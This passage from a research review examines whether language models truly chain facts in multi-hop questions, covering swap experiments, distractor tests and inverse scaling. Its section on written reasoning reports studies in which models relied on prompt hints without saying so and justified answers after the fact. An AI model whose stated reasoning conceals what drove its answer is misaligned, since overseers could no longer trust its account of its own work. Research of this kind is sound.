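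The plain loop may have failed here because it was trained on too few two-hop questions for each practised fact. Zhang and Chen used two, and four in a further test, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues used about seven. Zhang and Chen cite other experiments in which looped networks succeeded with about seven or more.

Zhang and Chen then built a looped network that, before its second pass, turns the bridge entity back into the form a written name has when it enters the network. One version answered 99% of the unpractised questions when they trained it only to predict answers. Real language models learn to predict every token, and when trained that way, the same version reached an average peak of 78% and then fell to 49%. It could still recall all the single facts, and in nearly all runs it still found the right bridge for at least 86% of the questions, but it could no longer use them in the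 second hop. Zhang and Chen don't know why.

Similarly, the models that struggled with shared birth years in *Physics of Language Models* could retrieve a fact from a short text but rarely follow a link to it. When the text stated a birth year directly, they correctly answered 99% to 100% of questions about it. These were base models, with no later training in reasoning or following instructions.

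Size alone doesn't explain that failure. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu reports that networks with under 100 million parameters can learn to follow several links almost perfectly if their training includes enough examples. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) describes how a small network learned such a task. It guessed at first, then abruptly switched to looking up the bridge in one layer and the answer in the next.

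Practice is probably also the main reason these failures can coexist with the success of frontier models. Ordinary writing often contains phrases such as "the capital of the country where she was born", so a large model has probably had practice using many well-known facts as second hops. SOCRATES excludes questions whose head and answer appeared together, but the second fact may still have followed a different first fact in training. GPT-4o may therefore be able to name the anthem of the country where a university is located for the same reason that the small network succeeds when it has practised the second fact. Few people write about the Nobel laureate of the year in which someone was born, which could be why questions that go through years are so much harder.

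The same account could explain why Balesni and colleagues' models failed when both facts were invented but had some success when the second was real. Only the real fact could have appeared as a second hop in the models' training before the experiment.

The match isn't perfect. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), fine-tuned models correctly answered only about 30% of two-hop questions when the new fact came first and led to a fact they already knew, but 81% to 89% when the new fact came last. The small network showed the reverse pattern. When the new fact comes last, however, the answer is the text that fine-tuning had just taught the model to produce, so the model could be right without using the bridge. The 30% is also close to the success rate Balesni and colleagues found on questions where the model recalled both facts.

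Frontier models have other advantages, including many more layers and, possibly in GPT-6 Astra's case, looping. To find out how much of their success depends on practice, researchers would need to know which facts a model had combined during training, and the companies don't publish that data.

### Whether written reasoning shows the route taken

A model's chain of thought might describe a different process from the one that produced its answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

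Models clearly use some of the steps they write. GPT-4o could answer few of the SOCRATES questions without writing out its steps and nearly all of them when it did, so it must have been using what it wrote. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found supporting evidence in the hidden states of DeepSeek V3, a large open model, as it solved chains of equations. Each intermediate value became readable there just before the model wrote it down. The model seemed to be working out each value as it went along, rather than finishing the calculation first and then making up an explanation.

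In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) report the most direct test of whether written steps affect a model's answers to multi-hop questions. They gave two small Qwen3 models chains of two to six invented facts and told them to write out every step. For each step, they prepared a version of the facts in which that step led to a different entity. They then took the hidden states from where the model wrote the different entity and swapped them into the original run. If the final answer depends on the written step, it should change to the one that follows from the different entity.

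In the four-billion-parameter model, the answer changed to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the swap was made at a random position. Replacing the original fact in the prompt's hidden states produced the predicted answer in 83% of cases, so the written steps had almost as much influence as the facts.

Most earlier tests edited the written text and let the model continue. On the same questions, this changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how faithful the reasoning is, because the model may detect the altered text and work from that. Their own method could understate it, because they replaced the hidden states at one layer and left the original name in the text and in the layers below. The true figure may lie between the two.

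In the smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the swap succeeded in 68% of cases with two hops but only 30% with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane read this as a sign that the model's written steps become decorative as the questions get harder. A simpler explanation is that the model must complete the rest of the altered chain correctly to reach the predicted answer, and it often makes mistakes. Editing the text succeeded only 9 to 19 percentage points more often across the range of chain lengths, so it must also have become much less effective on long chains. We would expect this if the model was making mistakes after the change.

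*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) reports that answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, were almost always independent of the hidden states in the written reasoning. A correct answer with a sensible explanation therefore doesn't establish that the model used the explanation. This result may not apply to a six-hop chain, because TruthfulQA questions seldom require a chain of facts and a model may know the answer before it starts to write.

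A model's written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced its answer. Brauer and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who put hints into prompts and found that reasoning models often relied on them without saying so. In some settings, the models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. Brauer and colleagues also cite Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), who found that models justified answers after the fact on ordinary comparison questions. However, Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that models find it hard to hide their reasoning when they can't do the task without writing it out.

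A correct chain of thought on a multi-hop question is fairly good evidence of how the model reached its answer if the model can't combine the facts without writing out the steps. GPT-6 Astra can do this silently on some long chains of facts. In those cases, its written steps may be accurate, but it could have reached the same answer without them. A chain of thought that names Shirley Temple and then Chief of Protocol would look the same whether or not the model needed to write it.

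### What a bridge entity inside the network proves

Finding the bridge entity, such as Stevie Wonder, in a hidden state shows that the model computed or recalled it while reading the question. This is evidence against the simplest shortcuts, since a model that only matches answer types would not have to identify the bridge. But the model may recall the bridge and still choose its answer by association.

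Zhang and Chen found that a network can identify the bridge entity almost every time and still fail to use it. They changed their looped network so that it passed the bridge entity to the second pass as a hidden state, without converting it back into the form of a written name. The network still identified the correct bridge for at least 99.9% of the unpractised questions, but it answered no more than about 3% of them correctly. Anyone who looked only for the bridge would have wrongly concluded that the network could reason over two hops.

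Large models can fail in a similar way. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, another large open model, to add two recalled numbers without writing any steps. When the models got the sum wrong, both numbers were often readable in their hidden states, but the sum was not.

A swap gives stronger evidence, especially when the researchers predict the new answer in advance. If replacing Stevie Wonder with another singer makes the model name that singer's mother, the model must be using the bridge. A change to some other answer is weaker evidence, because any damage to the network can change the answer. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, replacing Denmark with Jamaica changed the airport code in the answer from "CPH" to "SIN" rather than to Jamaica's "KIN". The country affected the answer, but the model didn't get from the new country to its airport.

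The best swap experiments also include a change that should make no difference. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) describes a looped network that follows chains of ten facts. Swapping in a different entity partway along the chain shifted the final answer towards the new chain. The answer stayed the same in more than 98% of cases when the replacement was the same entity taken from a different context. The final answer therefore depended on which entity the network had reached, and the swap itself caused little disruption.

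The effect of swapping the bridge also depends on timing. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines a model that reasons through a series of hidden states instead of written words. Swapping the bridge at the start of the series changed the answer to the predicted one in 90% of cases. By the fifth step this had fallen to 0.5%, because the model had already used the bridge. A failed swap at one point in the network therefore doesn't prove that the bridge was never used.

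A successful swap doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because a network can combine several routes to the same answer. Yang and colleagues point out that the route they found in the Llama 2 models may not be the one that contributes most to the output. A model could use the bridge when researchers strengthen it and still rely mainly on an association between the song and the answer. To check this, researchers would have to remove the bridge and see whether the model can still answer.

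## Whether larger models escape shortcuts or use subtler ones

Evidence from inside small or older models can't settle whether shortcuts disappear as models improve. There are three main views.

One view is that larger models learn a general way to join facts and no longer need shortcuts. If so, drops in performance should shrink towards zero on every kind of test, including those not yet designed. Bhuiya and colleagues hold instead that larger models stop matching words but find cues that are harder to spot. In that case, old tests should stop producing drops, while newly designed ones should still produce them. A third view is that models do join facts, but a near match can mislead them into a wrong answer. Drops should then persist when a distractor closely resembles the right path and mostly vanish when it doesn't.

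A model's accuracy could drop on a new distractor test because the model relies on subtler cues or because the distractors interfere with its reasoning. Changing the bridge entity in a question without added distractors would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that joins facts should change its answer to match, while one that relies on a cue often won't.

"Larger" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a model has more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that it belongs to a newer generation (which usually brings different training data and methods too), or that it reasons more before answering. Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others.

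### How the drops compare across models

In the 2024 experiment with fake paragraphs, the performance loss didn't shrink steadily as models got stronger. The table gives the F1 points each model lost over all its questions, followed by the relative drops.

| Model | Points lost | Relative drop | With two fakes | With four fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 12.0 | 26% | 23% | 36% |
| Llama-2-70B | 14.5 | 21% | 18% | 29% |
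| Mixtral-8x7B | 19.7 | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.4 | 32% | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | not reported | not reported | 8% | 15% |

Llama-2-13B lost the fewest points overall, but it also started with the lowest score. If fake paragraphs spoil a quarter of a model's correct answers, a model that starts at 80 loses 20 points and one that starts at 40 loses 10, though both are equally easy to mislead. As a share of the starting score, Llama-2-70B's drop was smaller than Llama-2-13B's.

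The models rank differently by another reasonable measure, the growth in their distance from a perfect score. With four fakes, GPT-4's distance grew by a factor of 2.6, from 8.9 points to 23.0. GPT-3.5's grew by the same factor, while Llama-2-13B's grew by only a quarter. This measure suits someone who wants to know how many extra errors to expect from a strong model. The relative drop is more useful for studying shortcuts, because it estimates how often misleading text spoils an answer the model would otherwise get right.

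Only the two Llama models allow a comparison of size within one family. The larger has about five times as many parameters, so the improvement from 26% to 21% looks modest. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is much wider, but those models may differ in far more than size, and GPT-4 answered a separate set of 250 questions. If half of those questions came with two fakes, GPT-4's 7.2-point loss on them is about nine answers.

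As with the two Llama models, the stronger model lost a smaller share of its score to the false chains in CRiT-QA. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% or 13%, depending on which of its reported scores is right, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 19%. If 13% is right, Gemini still lost more points than Qwen, because it started from a higher score.

When Lee and colleagues added misleading documents to MuSiQue, stronger models were not always harder to mislead than weaker ones from the same family. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% of its score, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 45%. The Qwen3 family showed the reverse, with the 4-billion-parameter model losing 77% and the 30-billion-parameter model losing 70%.

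### Experiments in which size hurts

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) found that larger models rely more on shortcuts. They gave models four labelled examples per prompt and asked them to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and whether social media posts were offensive. They added a cue, such as the word "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the examples with one label. They added the same cue to test items with the other label, so a model that had learned the cue would get them wrong.

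They report that the damage grew with model size, but that trend depends heavily on the largest model and on the cue word. Averaged over the four datasets, the cue word lowered the scores of Meta's OPT models by 8.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 5.4 at 2.7 billion, 9.4 at 6.7 billion and 18.9 at 13 billion. The cue sentence lowered the scores of all four models by between 29 and 33 points.

It's also unclear whether following the cue is a fault. The cue predicted the label perfectly in the prompt, and larger models are generally better at picking up patterns from examples. The smallest GPT-2 model barely reacted to the cue word, but it scored about 50% on the original reviews, the same as guessing. Multi-hop questions don't teach the model a shortcut in this way, so the result is only indirect evidence about them.

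A later paper, *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, also claimed that larger models use shortcuts more. Lituiev (2025), in a published peer review, judged this "not uniformly supported". The pattern held for Llama 2 models when the prompt included examples, but not when the prompt had no examples or asked for written reasoning. Lituiev accepted the paper's finding that written reasoning reduces reliance on shortcuts.

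Stronger evidence came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks that models get worse at as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes 99 submissions, 11 of which won prizes. One winning task added "not" to ordinary questions, as in "A beagle is not a type of", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models more or less guessed. Larger ones put more probability on "dog", the wrong answer, apparently because they could handle the question but missed the "not".

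McKenzie and colleagues call the unnegated question a distractor task, an easier task that a model can mistake for the real one. In a multi-hop test, type matching could be the distractor task. A weak model may choose almost any phrase from the paragraphs. A somewhat better model looks for the right type of answer and so picks the planted wrong answer. Only a model that checks the whole chain will reject it. Accuracy could therefore fall with model size before it rises.

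Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found that kind of reversal. They tried the eleven winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance fell with size and then recovered on six tasks, and improved throughout on one. It still got worse on the other four, but a single worked example in the prompt flattened or reversed the decline. The tasks were far from solved, since the largest model often did no better than the smallest. Still, a trend over a limited range of sizes does not reliably predict how larger models will perform.

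Another group of winning tasks gave prompts that conflicted with what the model had memorized. When told to end the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", larger models were more likely to choose "fonder", and GPT-4 scored below chance on such items. But stronger models evidently don't always rely more on memory. In the CRiT-QA tests by Yun and colleagues, replacing real facts with invented ones lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 16% and that of the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B by 34%.

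### When smaller models win on ordinary tests

Two studies from 2026 looked for inverse scaling in standard tests. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) gave 31 models 1,485 problems. Models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion on 115 of the problems (7.7%), while the larger models did better on 715.

Hakim then asked seven models to answer the 115 problems briefly. The larger models' accuracy rose by 26 points, which cut the smaller models' lead from 44 points to 15. The larger models overtook the smaller ones on the mathematics and science questions. Hakim concludes that long-winded answers had hidden an ability the larger models already had. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, wordiness would be an auxiliary factor.

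That may be partly right, but Hakim had selected these problems because the larger models failed them under the standard prompt. Some of these failures would disappear after almost any change to the prompt, just as people who barely fail an exam tend to do better when they retake it. Rewording the prompt without asking for brevity would show how much of the gain came from shorter answers. Brevity also did not narrow the gap on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The gap there went from 23.5 points to 24.3. Hakim's explanation is that these questions require a model to combine several sentences, so the extra words help. If so, the benefit of brevity may not extend to multi-hop questions.

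*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models that read both images and text, pairing models only within each of four families. Extended reasoning was turned off so that its effects would not be confused with those of size. For each pair of models and each type of question, the study counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and those that only the larger one did. The smaller model led by at least five questions in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%).

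Chance could produce many of these. If two equally good models disagree on 16 questions, the smaller one will win by five or more about 10% of the time. Saxena and colleagues treat their significance tests as exploratory because they used the same data to select the cases and to test them. Chance can't explain the most extreme ones, though. On jigsaw puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters correctly answered 44 questions that the 32-billion version got wrong, while the reverse happened on only 11. The puzzles don't require chaining facts, but they show that a larger model can be worse at a particular skill even when its overall score is higher.

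The effect of model size may depend on whether shortcuts work on the training data. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained small networks from scratch to decide whether a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules. In ordinary random problems, a conclusion that appears often is more likely to be provable, so a network can use the number of mentions as a shortcut. Vompa and Tammet added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which cut the correlation between mentions and provability from 0.43 to 0.08.

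With this and other changes to the training, networks with more layers were almost as accurate without written steps as with them. They still needed written steps for chains longer than those in training. This is some of the best support for the view that larger models escape shortcuts, since the researchers controlled both the training data and the network's size. But it supports only a conditional version of that view, because extra depth helped once the training had made the shortcuts unreliable.

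### Whether longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to check each step but also more chances to be misled. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested this with very easy questions. A typical prompt says that someone has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are, which is always two.

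Longer reasoning affects models differently. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it did little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable. When the irrelevant material was computer code, Claude's accuracy fell to about 80%, while o3's improved with a larger reasoning budget.

Gema and colleagues studied reasoning length in two ways. They told the model how much to reason, and they separately collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as reasoning got longer across the collected answers, but it showed no such fall when the researchers set the length.

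The difference matters because long answers may be a result of mistakes rather than their cause. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes the hypothesis that answers are short when the model starts well and long when it starts badly and struggles to correct itself. That could explain DeepSeek-R1's result, but it can't easily explain Claude's, because Claude's accuracy also fell when the researchers chose the length.

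Of these tasks, the most similar to joining facts was a set of logic puzzles in which each clue rules out some possibilities. A larger reasoning budget improved Claude Opus 4's accuracy on them, but the longer of its five answers tended to be worse. Extra reasoning seems to have helped when the task needed it, even though a long answer was a sign of error.

In another task, models had to predict students' grades. With more reasoning, some of them moved away from a sensible assumption and towards plausible but irrelevant details. This shift fits the subtler-cues view, applied to reasoning length rather than model size. But a few worked examples largely fixed the problem, which suggests that the models could use the right information once the examples showed what was relevant.

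Lee and colleagues also found that, with distractors present, accuracy declined as models reasoned for longer. Models wrote more and were right less often when the distractors more closely resembled the question. This resemblance could cause both effects, so longer reasoning may not itself reduce accuracy. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bae and colleagues in which distracting images lowered accuracy without making the reasoning longer.

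Tool use had a similar effect. When Lee and colleagues let models use search tools and calculators over several steps, the models did better on clean questions but worse on those with distractors. One explanation they offer is that later steps build on an early mistake. A model answering a multi-hop question could likewise choose the wrong bridge entity and then reason correctly about it in every later hop.

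*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on questions they had to answer from memory. More reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy. It often made models more willing to answer, and many of the extra answers were wrong. Some models also invented details that supported an early mistake.

### Why the trend is hard to establish

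Newer models can appear to escape shortcuts because of contamination, meaning that they saw the test material in training. A model that has memorised an answer can ignore a fake paragraph without reasoning. Bhuiya and colleagues have released their data, so later models may have seen the fake paragraphs too. Invented facts can also enter training data once they are published, though Yun and colleagues can rerun their automated method to produce new ones.

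The way researchers write distractors can cause a similar error. A later model might learn to recognise GPT-4's fake paragraphs as machine-written and prefer the Wikipedia ones, which would let it avoid the fakes without joining any facts. CRiT-QA reduces this risk because a language model also rewrote the correct paragraphs, though Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten text may still contain stylistic cues.

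Differences between model generations are also hard to explain, because a new model may have more parameters, better data and more training in reasoning, and companies seldom publish enough to separate the effects. The gains from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra on questions answered without written steps are strong evidence that newer models join more facts, but they don't show which change was responsible. Those tests also contained no planted wrong paths, so they don't measure how well the newer models resist such paths.

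The most basic difficulty is that people design these tests to find failures. When the older word-matching paragraphs had no effect on language models, Bhuiya and colleagues built harder ones that did. This fits the view that larger models use subtler cues, but it would also happen if models joined facts well, though imperfectly. Making a test harder and harder will eventually lower the scores of people as well as models.

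Chance can also make a distractor look effective. Suppose a researcher tries 20 kinds of distractor, none of which has any real effect, and measures each drop in accuracy with a standard error of 3 points. The largest measured drop will average about 5.6 points. Retesting that distractor on new questions would expose the error. The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize took a similar precaution by checking submissions on models that contestants couldn't use. This guards against flukes and the quirks of one model family, but the winning tasks were still selected because models failed on them, so they don't show how common such failures are.

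To properly test whether larger models use subtler cues, researchers would have to name a cue in advance and predict which wrong answer it produces. They could then plant the cue in new questions and see whether models choose that answer more often than other wrong ones. If several well-specified cues failed to mislead a new generation of models, that would be evidence that larger models escape shortcuts, though at present researchers usually respond to such failures by looking for a better test.

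### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Researchers would ideally isolate the effect of size by training models of different sizes on the same data with the same methods. Released model families only approximate this. Saxena and colleagues note that models that share a name can differ in their training data and in how their developers trained them to behave.

Every model should also answer the same new questions, with the same prompt and scoring. The baseline should contain as much text as the distractor version, with harmless paragraphs in place of misleading ones, so that a drop in score can't come from length alone. The comparison should also account for how each model uses extra computation to reason. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes extending one line of reasoning, voting among several complete answers, and searching among partial ones. These methods fail in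 different ways, so matching the amount of computation isn't enough to make two results comparable.

Differences in starting accuracy are harder to remove. One option is to take only the questions a model got right without distractors and count how many it gets wrong when distractors are added. But a model that answers inconsistently will get some of those wrong on a second attempt anyway. If it has a 90% chance of being right on each question, it will miss about 10% of them even when nothing has changed. Researchers would therefore need to run the version without distractors twice and subtract the loss between those two runs from the loss with distractors.

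People would need to take both versions too, because a 12% drop in a model's score is much stronger evidence of a shortcut if people's scores hardly change than if they fall by 10%.
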